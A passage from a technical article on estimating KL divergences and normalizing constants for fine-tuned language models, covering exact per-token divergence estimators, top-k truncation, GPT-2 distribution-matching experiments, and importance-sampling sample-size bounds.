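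*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) tests this correction on a GPT-2 model of film reviews, fine-tuned to write positive ones. The experiment used 512 prompts and 4,000 samples per prompt. The plain average of log-ratios gave an estimate of 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 at one sample per prompt. The correction changed the estimate to 6.28 nats and the standard deviation to 2.54.

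The difference of 0.48 means that a(x)/π(x) averaged about 0.52 in their samples when it should have averaged 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability, and the high variance to rare negative reviews that were much more probable before fine-tuning. Missing some of those reviews would lower the average even without numerical instability. In the four-output example, an extreme case, the fine-tuned model never produces output 1, which has 90% of the base model's probability. The average of a(x)/π(x) is therefore 0.10, and the corrected estimate converges to 2.09 nats instead of 2.99.

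### Exact divergences at each token

Amini and colleagues propose a different way to keep the estimate non-negative. The log-ratio of a text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. At every position, both models provide probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but the sampled log-ratio uses only those of the token drawn. Their estimator replaces each token's log-ratio with the average over all possible next tokens, which is the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives each 0.5. The sampled log-ratio is 0.59 nine times in ten and −1.61 otherwise, while the exact divergence is always 0.37.

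The texts still come from the fine-tuned model, so the two distributions are compared given earlier tokens that this model generated. The sum of the exact divergences along a sampled text is an unbiased estimate of KL(π‖a), and none of its terms can be negative. Replacing a random quantity with its conditional average is called Rao-Blackwellization.

The method adds little computation. A model already multiplies its internal representation by a matrix with one row per vocabulary item to get the next-token probabilities, and summing over the vocabulary takes much less computation than that multiplication. In the film-review experiment, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11 with one sample per prompt and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. With one sample per prompt, the method cut the variance by about half, roughly as much as doubling the number of samples would.

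Amini and colleagues also state a theorem that the variance can never exceed that of the sampled log-ratios. This is true at each position separately, but it does not hold in general for the sum. Suppose the four outputs are the two-token texts AA, AB, BA and BB. The fine-tuned model almost always writes AB or BA:

| Text | Sampled log-ratios of the two tokens | Total | Exact divergences | Total |
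|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | −0.44 + 3.43 | 2.99 | 0.44 + 3.43 | 3.87 |
| BA | 1.75 + 1.25 | 3.00 | 0.44 + 1.23 | 1.67 |

The sampled log-ratios differ widely between the two texts, but each text has a low value at one position and a high value at the other, so the totals are nearly the same. Averaging over the first token replaces both −0.44 and 1.75 with 0.44, which no longer offsets the difference at the second position. Both methods have the correct mean of 2.99, but the standard deviation of a single draw is 0.22 with sampled log-ratios and 1.08 with exact divergences.

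This case is likely when a model fits a filter target well. If the fit is perfect, log(π(x)/a(x)) equals −log Z for every text the model can produce, so a single sampled log-ratio gives KL(π‖a) without error, while the exact divergences can still vary from text to text. Similarly, for a reward target, log(π(x)/P(x)) is almost constant near a perfect fit, so estimating its reward and base-model parts separately can add noise that would otherwise cancel. It is sensible to compute both versions from the same texts and compare their spread.

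Exact next-token divergences do not help estimate log Z. They also do not apply directly to KL(π‖p), because the target's next-token probabilities are as hard to compute as Z.

### Keeping only the most probable tokens

Computing exact divergences during training requires storing both models' probabilities for every possible next token at every position, and current vocabularies contain 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, reduce this storage with a top-k estimator. It sums the terms of the divergence exactly over the k most probable tokens under the fine-tuned model. It then samples one of the remaining tokens and adds its log-ratio multiplied by the remaining tokens' total probability.

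Suppose the top k tokens have 99% of the probability. If the extra token has a log-ratio of 5, it adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. Reusing the token already in the sampled text would avoid the extra draw, but that token would fall outside the top k only once in 100 positions on average, and would then add the full 5. Both methods give the right average, but the separate draw has lower variance.

The estimate is unbiased for any k. With k = 0 it is the ordinary sampled log-ratio, and with k equal to the vocabulary size it is the exact divergence. Values in between use less memory than the exact computation, but the estimate is somewhat noisier and can be negative.

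Leaving out the sampled token removes its noise but introduces a bias, which can have either sign. If the top k tokens have a total probability of 0.90 under the fine-tuned model and 0.95 under the base model, the truncated sum can be as low as −0.05 at that position. In a synthetic test, Zhang and Ba found that truncation estimated the gradient better from small samples, while the full, unbiased estimator did better once the sample was large enough. They also trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, using k = 32. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 42.2% with truncation and 42.3% with the full estimator. These results concern training, where some bias may be harmless. In measurement, averaging over many texts reduces the noise but not the bias.

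The maximum bias depends on the probability of the discarded tokens. *TROLL* (2025), which uses truncated divergences to limit the size of training steps, gives a bound for keeping 256 tokens out of 151,936. If the discarded tokens have at most 0.00001 of the probability, the truncated divergence understates the true one by at most about 0.00076 nats per position, which could add up to 0.38 nats over a text of 500 tokens. The bound assumes that the other model gives the discarded tokens almost no probability, so the usual error should be much smaller.

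Truncation does not necessarily save time. In *JuDi* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, the full-vocabulary divergence ran 1.8 times faster than the fastest top-k version, because finding the k largest probabilities took longer than summing over all of them. The top-k versions took 0.125 to 0.130 milliseconds regardless of k. The reason to truncate is therefore to save memory, and this reason is weaker for measurement than for training. An evaluation computes no gradients, so it can calculate the exact divergence at each position, add it to the total and discard the probabilities before the next.

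## What the estimates showed in fine-tuning experiments

Between 2020 and 2023, three teams with overlapping members, many of them at Naver Labs Europe, measured how far language models were from an explicit target during fine-tuning. Most of their experiments used the smallest GPT-2 and texts of up to 40 tokens. This model is very small by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But the teams used several methods to train models toward the same targets and reported both distances and pass rates, so readers can see where the two measures conflict.

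### Seventeen filters on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 toward 17 filter targets. Nine required a single word, ranging from "US", which appears in 0.7% of the base model's texts, to "amusing", which appears in 0.006%. Four required a word from a list on a topic such as kitchen or politics, and four required a classifier to assign a label such as "very positive" or "clickbait". The forward KL for a filter is −log Z before training, so it started at 5.0 nats for "US" and 9.7 nats for "amusing".

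The experiments compared distributional policy gradient training, which lowers forward KL divergence, with three kinds of reinforcement learning. The first maximized the pass rate alone. The second maximized the average of P(x), which favours texts that pass and are also probable under the base model. The third maximized the pass rate minus a penalty for KL divergence from the base model, using PPO, a standard algorithm that limits the size of each update.

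Every ten updates, they estimated the divergences using 2,048 texts drawn from the full distribution, although they used top-p decoding to measure diversity. Their method's forward KL fell steadily and was lower and more stable than that of the other three methods. They published these results as curves, without a table of final values.

The methods ranked differently by pass rate. Training only to maximize the pass rate reached the maximum early in training, and outputs from the KL-penalized method also passed slightly more often than those from distributional training. The method that came closest to the target still averaged below a 100% pass rate when training stopped.

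The comparison with the KL-penalized method was not entirely fair. That method used batches of 256 texts, while distributional training used batches of 2,048. The KL penalty was also set to keep the model about 6 nats from the base. A model that matches a filter target exactly is −log Z nats from the base, which is more than 6 for seven of the nine words, so the penalty worked against reaching the target for those words.

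Some of the published samples show a large distance between the model and its target without any estimate of Z. For the "very positive" filter, two sentences made up 7,978 of 10,000 outputs from the KL-penalized model. The target gives any particular sentence very little probability, so the total variation distance must be about 0.8 or more. If these samples came from top-p decoding, this bound applies to the decoded distribution, and the model's full distribution could be somewhat closer to the target.

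The samples used to estimate Z came from the proposal, which changed during training. For the single-word filters, Z is the word's frequency under the base model, so an independent check was available, but the paper does not compare its estimates with those frequencies. The frequencies are also uncertain, since Khalifa and colleagues list "Wikileaks" at 8 in 100,000, ten times the figure that Go and colleagues give. A tenfold difference in Z changes the estimated forward KL by 2.3 nats if the other term is correct.

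### Biographies and requirements on averages

For the biography model, Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of women from 7.4% to 36.7%, against a goal of 50%, according to their table (the main text gives 35.6%). When they set goals for four professions at once, art rose from about 10% to 32% and science from 1.5% to 20%, both with a goal of 40%. Sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9% and business from 10.9% to 10.2%, both with a goal of 10%. They describe all four results as close to the goals, but the share for science was only half its goal.

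They also combined a requirement on every text with a requirement on the average. Every biography had to be about someone in a given profession, and half had to be about women:

| Required profession | Biographies with that profession | Biographies about women |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Such percentages give a minimum distance to the target. Grouping texts into categories can hide differences between two distributions but not create them, so the divergence between the category shares is never larger than that between the full distributions. For the single requirement on women, the shares of 50% and 36.7% give a forward KL of at least 0.04 nats and a total variation distance of at least 0.13.

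The base model was only 0.65 nats from this target. This distance can be calculated from the 7.4% share alone, because the target changes the balance between the two groups but keeps the relative probabilities within each group. Training may have changed those relative probabilities, but the share of women doesn't measure that.

### When to replace the proposal

After every 20,480 draws, Khalifa and colleagues used those draws to estimate the forward KL of both the trained model and the current proposal. If the trained model had the smaller forward KL, they made it the new proposal. An earlier version of the method compared the two models on held-out texts, but a target defined only by a formula has no such texts.

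The first comparisons for rare words used very little data. When the base model is the proposal, only passing texts have a non-zero weight, and 20,480 draws contain "Vampire" about twice on average. The rule's outcome then depends on whether the trained model gives those one or two texts a higher probability than the base model does. Training has just raised the probability of those same texts, so the comparison is biased towards replacing the proposal. A fresh batch of draws would remove this bias.

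Even so, the rule sped up training, and the gain was larger for rarer words. A batch of 2,048 base-model texts contains "Vampire" only 0.18 times on average, so about five batches in six have no passing text and leave the model unchanged. Once the proposal has learned to use the word, most batches contain a passing text and update the model.

The rule worked about as well with total variation distance (TVD) as with forward KL, but the two versions can disagree. In the four-output example, the forward KL is 2.30 nats for the base model and 2.76 for the fine-tuned model, so the KL rule keeps the base model as the proposal. The TVDs are 0.90 and 0.499, so the TVD rule switches to the fine-tuned model. That would be a mistake, because estimating Z equally well takes about 28 times as many draws from the fine-tuned model. The experiments may not have produced such a case, since training on forward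 KL heavily penalizes giving very little probability to outputs that hold half of the target's mass.

### Subtracting the constant to reduce noise

Korbak and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten tasks with GPT-2. Six were filters: two for single words ("amazing" and "WikiLeaks"), two for word lists (politics and science), and two for sentiment (positive and negative). The other four used the biography model and set goals for the share of women, professions, or both. They ran the reinforcement learning methods only on the six filters, because the other four set requirements on averages.

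The results agreed with the earlier ones. Reward maximization quickly reached high pass rates but moved far from the base model and lost diversity. The KL penalty limited how far the model moved, but diversity still fell and training was very unstable. Distribution matching stayed closer to the base model and kept its diversity.

The main addition was a baseline, which means subtracting Z from the weights. In the four-output example, with draws from the fine-tuned model, the weights are about 0.05 for outputs 2 and 3 and about 50 for output 4. Without a baseline, every weight is positive, so each draw raises the probability of the output drawn. A batch that misses output 4 therefore reinforces outputs that the model already produces too often. Subtracting Z = 0.10 changes the weights for outputs 2 and 3 to about −0.05, so the same batch lowers their probabilities.

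An inaccurate estimate of Z does not bias these updates, because subtracting any constant multiple of π(x)/q(x) leaves the average update unchanged. But it can remove the benefit of the subtraction. For example, missing output 4 gives an estimate of 0.05, which makes the weights for outputs 2 and 3 almost zero, so the model learns almost nothing from the batch.

The baseline made the most difference with small batches. With the baseline, the model used "amazing" in half its texts after a million training samples in batches of 256, and after four million in batches of 2,048. Without it, the model trained on batches of 256 never reached 50%. The forward KL was also lower with the baseline at every batch size, so here a higher pass rate came with a smaller distance to the target.

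In a separate test on two tasks, with three random seeds each, the baseline reduced the variance of the updates. The average magnitude of the corrected weights also fell during training, which indicates that the total variation distance was shrinking. The samples came from an adaptive proposal, as in the earlier work. The main text describes no independent check of Z.

### Training on one divergence and scoring on four

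To test whether the choice of divergence matters, Go and colleagues trained models to minimize forward KL, reverse KL, total variation distance or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, then estimated all four for every model. All four have the same minimum if a model can represent its target exactly. Otherwise, minimizing each one may lead to a different approximation to the target.

| Target | Best results | Weakest results |
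|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment, exponential reward | Reverse-KL training on reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon training overall on the rest | Reverse-KL training on the other three measures |
| A required word | Training on any divergence other than forward KL | Forward-KL training, even on forward KL |
| Biographies of scientists, half of them women | Reverse-KL training | Forward-KL training |

Training a model to minimize a divergence does not always give the lowest value of that divergence. In the experiments with required words, every model trained on another divergence had a lower forward KL than the model trained on forward KL. Go and colleagues had tuned the training settings for forward KL, so the settings did not put that model at a disadvantage.

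They attribute the poor results of forward-KL training to noise. Their method treats each divergence as a reward that depends on p(x)/π(x), the target's probability for a text relative to the model's. These are the rewards in the four-output example, leaving out a constant that does not affect the average update:

| Training objective | Outputs 2 and 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.50 | 500 |
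| Reverse KL | −0.69 | 6.2 |
| Total variation distance | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.29 | 5.5 |

The fine-tuned model produces output 4 once in 1,000 draws, so only 23% of batches of 258 texts contain it. With forward KL, each of those batches causes a very large update. The Jensen–Shannon reward still strongly favours output 4, but a single draw of it changes the model much less. Larger batches reduce the noise, but forward-KL training was still behind when Go and colleagues increased the batch size to 2,048 for "amazing".

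In another experiment that supports this explanation, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews was trained to match the original GPT-2. The two models have the same architecture, so an exact match was possible. Forward-KL training was again much slower than the alternatives, and its total variation distance increased. Reverse-KL training lost diversity at first but later recovered it. Because the target is an ordinary language model, its Z is exactly 1 and it can be sampled directly, so it would be a good test case for all the estimators.

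Training on total variation distance can produce a worse fit when the base model starts close to the target. Go and colleagues used a classifier that scores how respectfully a text describes a group, and tried to raise the score for texts about Muslims to the level for texts about Christians. The average ratio of the two scores rose from 0.68 to 0.80. The base model was already close to this target, so p(x)/π(x) was close to 1 for many texts. The total variation reward jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 at a ratio of 1, which made the updates noisy and the final fit worse.

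The sentiment experiment has the clearest conflict between pass rates and distance from the target. Reverse-KL training, which in this experiment is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, would look like the best of the four methods if judged by individual outputs. It reached the highest average sentiment score, and its texts had a perplexity of 53, compared with 59 to 60 for the other methods. Lower perplexity means the texts are more predictable to a separate language model, which researchers often take as a sign of fluency. But the texts were also more alike, and the model did poorly on the three other divergences.

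Go and colleagues estimated Z from draws from the model being trained, so some of these findings are more secure than others. When draws miss part of the target, the estimated distances tend to be too small. The narrow reverse-KL model was the most likely to look better than it was because of this error, but it still scored badly on forward KL, so that result is fairly safe. The result for required words is less secure, because the models that beat forward-KL training could have appeared closer by missing more of the target. Go and colleagues checked Z directly only for "amazing" with an exponential reward, which makes a large error unlikely for that word but gives little evidence about the rarer ones.

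### Pass rates that are too high

For an exponential target, a higher pass rate is not always better. Go and colleagues also trained models toward exponential targets, with a reward of 1 for texts containing a required word. In a table of results for the word tasks, the average pass rates were 45% for forward KL, 60% for total variation distance, 60% for reverse KL and 66% for Jensen–Shannon. These results are presumably for the exponential targets, because reverse-KL training is impossible with a hard filter.

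These pass rates seem low, but the target distribution may not pass much more often. If a word appears in a fraction s of base-model texts, the target's pass rate is s · exp(1/β)/Z. With β = 0.1, the value from their sentiment experiment, this gives:

| Required word | Frequency in base-model texts | Pass rate of the target |
|---|---|---|
| amazing | 1 in 1,000 | 96% |
| restaurant | 6 in 10,000 | 93% |
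| amusing | 6 in 100,000 | 57% |
| Wikileaks | 8 in 1,000,000 | 15% |

The average is 65%, almost exactly what Jensen–Shannon training achieved. This match does not show that each word had the right rate, and the experiments may have used a different β. But with these numbers, a model that used "Wikileaks" in every text would have a perfect pass rate and a total variation distance of at least 0.85. The filter target for the same word would require a pass rate of 100%. Judging a model's fit from its pass rate therefore requires knowing which target it was trained toward.

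### Results on larger models

Go and colleagues also repeated the sentiment experiment on larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The average sentiment score improved with size, and the ranking of the four objectives stayed about the same. They tracked only the sentiment score and the diversity of the texts here, so the results do not show whether larger models came closer to their targets.

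Some recent methods learn Z during training instead of estimating it by importance sampling. *PowerFlow* (2026) learns a separate value for each query. In an experiment on FlowRL, a similar method, *GFlowRL* (2026) replaced the learned log Z with random numbers at each step. The numbers had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, to match the values FlowRL normally learns. The average score was 36.19 with random numbers and 35.63 with the learned values.

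*GFlowRL* interprets this as evidence that the learned value contributes little beyond noise, but the result does not show that the learned value was inaccurate. Methods of this kind minimize the squared difference between log π(x) and log P(x) − log Z. When the texts come from the current model, any error in log Z that does not depend on the sampled text averages out of the update. Random numbers could therefore replace even a perfectly accurate log Z without changing the average direction of training.

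A synthetic test in the same paper gives more direct evidence about fit. The target was a mixture of three separate Gaussians in 100 dimensions. FlowRL spread its samples almost uniformly and missed the three peaks, whether log Z was learned or random. Benchmark scores barely changed when log Z was random, so they cannot replace such a test. A reverse KL calculated from those random values would vary by about 1 nat from one step to the next.

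## How many samples the constant needs

The relative variance of Ẑ is χ²(p‖q)/N, so a relative standard error of ε takes about

N = χ²(p‖q)/ε²

draws. In the four-output example, estimating Z to within 10% takes 9/0.01 = 900 draws from the base model, or 249/0.01, about 25,000, from the fine-tuned model. Roughly two-thirds of the estimates then fall within 10% of Z. Four times as many draws raise that share to about 95%.

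A similar rule holds for self-normalized averages under the target. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, review a bound of 4(1 + χ²)/N on the mean squared error for any function with values between −1 and 1. They also prove that the estimate is badly wrong for some function when N is far below 1 + χ². In the example, the average of this function is the target's share on outputs 2 and 3, which is 0.5. With 25 draws from the fine-tuned model, this second result gives at least a 90% chance that the sample misses output 4, which makes the estimated share 1.

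The variance rule is safe, but it can require far more draws than necessary, because a very rare text with an enormous weight can dominate the variance while adding almost nothing to Z.

### The exponential of the KL divergence

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2018) gives a different rule. Roughly exp(KL(p‖q)) draws are necessary and sufficient, so a divergence of 5 nats requires about 150 draws and one of 30 nats requires about 10¹³. At a thousand texts a second, 10¹³ draws would take over 300 years.

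The density ratio R(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight divided by Z, and the KL divergence L = KL(p‖q) is the average of log R over texts from the target. Suppose log R is close to L for nearly all of those texts. Each of them is then about exp(L) times rarer under the proposal than under the target. Together they have nearly all of the target's probability, so they have only about exp(−L) of the proposal's. A sample much larger than exp(L) contains many of them, but a much smaller one probably contains none, and Ẑ then comes out far too low.

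The theorem puts numbers on both sides. With N = exp(L + t) draws, the average relative error of Ẑ is at most

exp(−t/4) + 2 · √(target probability that log R > L + t/2)

With N = exp(L − t) draws, the chance that Ẑ reaches even (1 − δ)Z is at most

exp(−t/2) + (target probability that log R ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ)

Both bounds are useful only if log R rarely differs from L by more than about t/2, which is the concentration condition. The constants are also loose. Reducing the first term to 0.1 requires t = 9.2, which multiplies the number of draws by 10,000, and Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds. The theorem therefore gives the required sample size only on a logarithmic scale, and a requirement a hundred times larger or smaller would still be consistent with it.

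They compare the two rules on binomial distributions, which can model very simple text. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each A or B, and the probability of A is 50% under the proposal and 70% under the target. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the KL rule gives about 3,700 draws. The chi-squared divergence is 2.8 million, so the variance rule gives 280 million draws at ε = 0.1. Most of that variance comes from texts with around 85 As, which the target produces less than 1% of the time.

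But 3,700 draws would not give 10% accuracy either. About half of the target's probability lies on texts with a ratio above exp(L), and a sample of size exp(L) usually misses most of those texts, so the estimate is typically about half of Z. The log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats here, and a good estimate needs enough draws to cover its upper range as well as its mean. In much larger systems, the spread becomes small compared with L, and the rule becomes more accurate.

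### A log ratio split between two values

When the base model is the proposal for a filter target, the ratio is 1/Z on every passing text, so concentration is perfect. In the example, exp(KL) is 10, which is the average number of draws until one passes. The number of samples rises from 10 to 900 because the pass rate has to be measured precisely.

With the fine-tuned model as the proposal, the forward KL is 2.76 nats, so the rule gives only exp(2.76), or about 16, draws. Sixteen draws include output 4 less than 2% of the time, and without it the estimate of Z is 0.05 when the true value is 0.10. The rule fails because the KL is an average of log ratios, and no output has a log ratio near 2.76. Outputs 2 and 3, which together have half of the target's probability, each have a log ratio of −0.69, and output 4, which has the other half, has a log ratio of 6.21.

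In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) found the condition that replaces concentration. For a sequence of problems that get harder as the sample grows, they prove that Ẑ/Z converges to 1 exactly when R(x)/N converges to 0 for texts drawn from the target. This means the target must put almost no probability on texts whose ratio is comparable to N or larger. In the example, R is 500 half the time, so N has to be many times 500, and the number 16 does not affect how large N must be.

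The KL divergence can also overstate how many draws are needed. If 1% of the target has a log ratio of 1,000 and the proposal fits the rest, the divergence is about 10 nats and the rule prescribes 22,000 draws, though a handful would already give 99% of Z. Beh and colleagues show that a cruder rule holds without concentration: the estimate converges whenever log N grows much faster than the KL divergence. They also show that a proposal passes a filter with probability at least exp(−KL(p‖q)), so a forward KL of 5 nats guarantees at least one passing draw in 150 on average. A high pass rate does not mean that few draws are enough, since the fine-tuned model always passes and still needs 25,000.

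### Coverage and its integral

Since the mean of log R can mislead in both directions, it makes sense to look at the whole distribution of R. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, do this with two quantities. The coverage at level M is the target probability of texts whose ratio is at least M:

Cov_M(p‖q) = sum of p(x) over texts with p(x)/q(x) ≥ M

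Despite the name, a small value is good. It means that the proposal rarely underrates a text by a factor of M or more. The integrated coverage adds this up over all levels from 0 to M:

ICov_M(p‖q) = ∫₀ᴹ Cov_t(p‖q) dt

A text with ratio R counts towards the integral at every level up to R or M, whichever is smaller, so the integral equals the average of min(R, M) under the target. Dividing by M gives the average of min(R/M, 1), in which a text has weight 1 if its ratio is at least M and weight R/M otherwise. This average falls towards zero as M grows if q can produce every text that the target can.

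The rule is to find the M at which ICov_M/M has fallen to about ε. Then, up to a constant factor, M/ε draws are enough to estimate Z to within a relative error of ε. The proof splits the texts at M:

1. Texts with a ratio above M make up a share Cov_M of Z. This share is at most ICov_M/M, which is at most ε, so missing all of them lowers the estimate by no more than a fraction ε. The same small share also makes it unlikely that they push the estimate far too high.
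2. The remaining texts have bounded weights. Their relative variance per draw is at most ICov_M, which is at most εM. Averaging M/ε draws divides this by M/ε and leaves ε², a standard error of ε.

The variance rule has no equivalent of the first step, because it counts every text, including those a sample can miss and still give an accurate enough estimate. The table applies all three rules to the filter target at ε = 0.1.

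| | Draws from base a | Draws from fine-tuned π |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio R on outputs 2 and 3 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Ratio R on output 4 | 10 | 500 |
| exp(KL(p‖q)) | 10 | 16 |
| Largest value of ICov_M | 10 | 250 |
| M at which ICov_M/M = 0.1 | 100 | 2,500 |
| M/ε | 1,000 | 25,000 |
| χ²(p‖q)/ε² | 900 | 25,000 |

The coverage rule and the variance rule nearly agree here. Once M exceeds every ratio, the integral equals the average ratio under the target, which is 1 + χ², and the coverage rule becomes (1 + χ²)/ε². Output 4 has half of the target's probability, so it can't be left out under any rule.

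The rules give very different sample counts when the proposal neglects only a small part of the target. Suppose a proposal fits 99% of the target almost perfectly and gives the last 1% a probability of 10⁻⁹. The chi-squared divergence is 100,000, so the variance rule requires ten million draws at ε = 0.1. Under the integrated coverage rule, M is 11 and about 110 draws are enough, because missing the last 1% lowers the estimate by only 1% of Z. At ε = 0.005, a 1% error is too large, and both rules require four billion draws. For the 100-token texts above, the coverage rule requires roughly 16 million draws at ε = 0.1, while the other two rules give 3,700 and 280 million.

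### Why no estimator can always do better

Suppose the filter in the example also rejected output 4. The constant would then be 0.05, and the fine-tuned model would fit its target almost perfectly. If a sample from the model doesn't include output 4, the texts and their weights are the same under both filters, so no method that uses only the sample can tell whether the constant is 0.05 or 0.10.

Block and Shetty's lower bound uses a subtler version of this pair. In one problem, all the weights are equal. In the other, about one draw in M/ε has a much larger weight, and these draws account for a fraction ε of Z. The two constants therefore differ by a fraction ε, but the problems look identical until one of the large weights appears. An estimator that is accurate to within ε on both problems needs on the order of M/ε draws.

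This is a worst case, and particular problems can have shortcuts. For example, with only four possible outputs, adding up the scores of the distinct outputs seen so far gives the exact value of Z once all three passing outputs have appeared. With real texts, though, nearly every draw is new, and the distinct texts in a sample usually make up a negligible part of Z.

### What a bound on each divergence guarantees

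In practice nobody knows the distribution of R, but we may have a bound on some divergence between the target and the proposal. How much the bound helps depends on how heavily the divergence penalizes large ratios. The table uses the true divergences for the example's fine-tuned model as the bounds, sets ε = 0.1, and omits constant factors.

| Known bound | Draws that suffice | In the example |
|---|---|---|
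| TVD at most 0.499 | No finite number | None |
| KL(p‖q) at most 2.76 | exp(KL/ε)/ε | About 10¹³ |
| χ²(p‖q) at most 249 | χ²/ε² | About 25,000 |

Total variation distance ignores how large the ratio of target to proposal probability is. At a distance of 0.499, the proposal might give almost half of the target a probability of zero, or one too small for it ever to be sampled. Z could then be about twice the estimate from any number of draws. Sanz-Alonso also found, in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016), that total variation distance gives weaker lower bounds on the sample size than the KL or chi-squared divergence.

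A KL bound limits the average of log R. If the average is 2.76, roughly a tenth of the target can have a log ratio of 27.6, ten times the average. That tenth contributes 10% of Z, so an estimate accurate to 10% has to include it, and finding it takes on the order of exp(27.6) draws or more. This is why ε appears in the exponent, and why the same divergence can lead to 16 draws under a theorem that assumes log R stays near its mean but 10¹³ under one that assumes nothing about its spread. Block and Shetty construct problems that need about 10¹³ draws, so the larger number is not just an artefact of the proof.

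A chi-squared bound limits the average of R itself. If the average is 250, at most a tenth of the target can have a ratio above 2,500, which leads to the variance rule again. With divergences that penalize large ratios even more heavily, the required number of samples grows more slowly with the divergence, but the factor 1/ε² remains. Even when no ratio exceeds 4, estimating Z to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² draws, much like estimating the bias of a coin.

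A small forward KL is therefore weak evidence that Z is easy to estimate with the fine-tuned model as the proposal, especially if the KL is estimated from the same samples used to estimate Z.

### The median of means

Block and Shetty's upper bound uses a modified average that splits the N draws into k groups of equal size, averages the weights within each group, and takes the median of the k averages. A single enormous weight can distort its own group's average but hardly moves the median.

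*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) explains why taking the median of the group averages works. If a group has m draws and the weights have standard deviation σ, its average is within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off than that only if at least half of the group averages are. With k groups, the probability of this is at most exp(−k/8), which is below 1% for 37 groups.

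The advantage shows when one wants high confidence. For a chance δ of failure, the guaranteed error of the plain average is σ/√N times 1/√δ, while for the median of means the multiplier is √(32 · log(1/δ)):

| Chance of failure δ | Plain average | Median of means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 21 |

The plain average often does better than its guarantee. In the example, no weight exceeds 50, and the average is within 10% of Z 99% of the time with about 165,000 draws from the fine-tuned model, fewer than either guarantee requires. The median of means is meant for weights with much heavier tails. Lugosi and Mendelson show that it still works, though it converges more slowly, when the variance is infinite but a slightly lower moment is finite. On a finite set of texts, the variance is always finite if q is positive everywhere, but it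 can be so large that a guarantee based on it is useless.

The median of means can hide the fact that there are too few draws. If 1,000 draws from the fine-tuned model are split into 37 groups of 27, nearly every group lacks output 4, so the median is almost always 0.05. The plain average of all the draws misses output 4 in only 37% of samples. Each group has to be large enough to give a reasonable estimate on its own, and grouping cannot make up for texts missing from the sample.

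If the only aim is to avoid underestimating Z, Block and Shetty give a method that needs fewer samples. They take a high quantile of the individual weights, chosen so that the estimate is very unlikely to fall below (1 − ε)Z. But the estimate can be up to M times too high. In the example, with draws from the base model, it would be 1, which is the weight of any passing text and ten times the true constant. A reverse KL computed with it would be 2.3 nats too high.

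### Drawing from the target takes fewer samples

Block and Shetty show that producing a text from the target can be easier than estimating its constant when one has only draws from a proposal and their weights. For many classical counting problems, the two tasks are about equally hard, because these problems can be solved piece by piece, and a method that samples the solutions to each smaller piece can also count them.

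Their sampler draws N texts from q and returns one of them. It assigns the texts increasing random arrival times, with gaps drawn from an exponential distribution, divides each time by the text's weight, and returns the text with the smallest result. A heavily weighted text can win even if it arrives late. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant does not change the winner, so the method does not need Z. The returned text has a distribution within ε of the target in total variation distance if

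N ≥ 2M · log(3/ε), where Cov_M(p‖q) ≤ ε/3

This condition involves the coverage at a single level, while estimating Z depends on the integral. It also has a logarithm in place of the factor 1/ε. For the filter target, the numbers of draws from the base model are:

| Accuracy ε | To return one text within ε of the target | To estimate Z to within ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 44 | 90,000 |

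Sampling requires only one passing text, and 22 draws contain at least one 90% of the time. Estimating Z requires measuring how often texts pass, and halving the error takes four times as many draws. With the fine-tuned model as the proposal, about 800 draws are enough to return one text within 0.1 of the target, while estimating Z takes 25,000.

Knowing Z does little to reduce the number of draws that sampling needs. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, studied the same task when the normalized ratio p(x)/q(x) is known. Up to logarithmic factors, a KL bound guarantees success after exp(KL/ε) draws and a chi-squared bound after χ²/ε, while a bound on total variation distance again guarantees nothing. They also prove nearly matching lower bounds.

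Best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score, depends on coverage in a similar way. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that it succeeds exactly when the pretrained model gives enough probability to good answers. The paper also gives theoretical reasons why next-token training should improve this coverage faster than it improves the training loss, and without depending on text length as the loss does. If that holds in practice, many base models should be workable proposals for drawing good texts, even where estimating Z from them still takes many samples.

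A system can therefore generate well without anyone being able to certify that it does. If the sampler selects each output from 800 texts drawn from the fine-tuned model, the outputs are within 0.1 of the target in total variation distance. But a single batch of 800 misses output 4 45% of the time, and then its estimate of Z is 0.05. Pooling the batches behind about 30 outputs would give an estimate within 10%, as long as they all share the same constant. Even the sampler's guarantee depends on knowing an M with good coverage, and a batch without output 4 looks exactly like a batch from a model that matches its target.

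## What goes wrong when the samples miss part of the target

Ẑ is unbiased, so its errors cancel over many repetitions. But an evaluation usually runs only once, and a single estimate can be far more likely to fall below Z than above it. The table shows what can happen with 100 draws from the fine-tuned model in the four-output example:

| Times output 4 appears | Probability | Ẑ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0.05 |
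| 1 | 9.1% | 0.55 |
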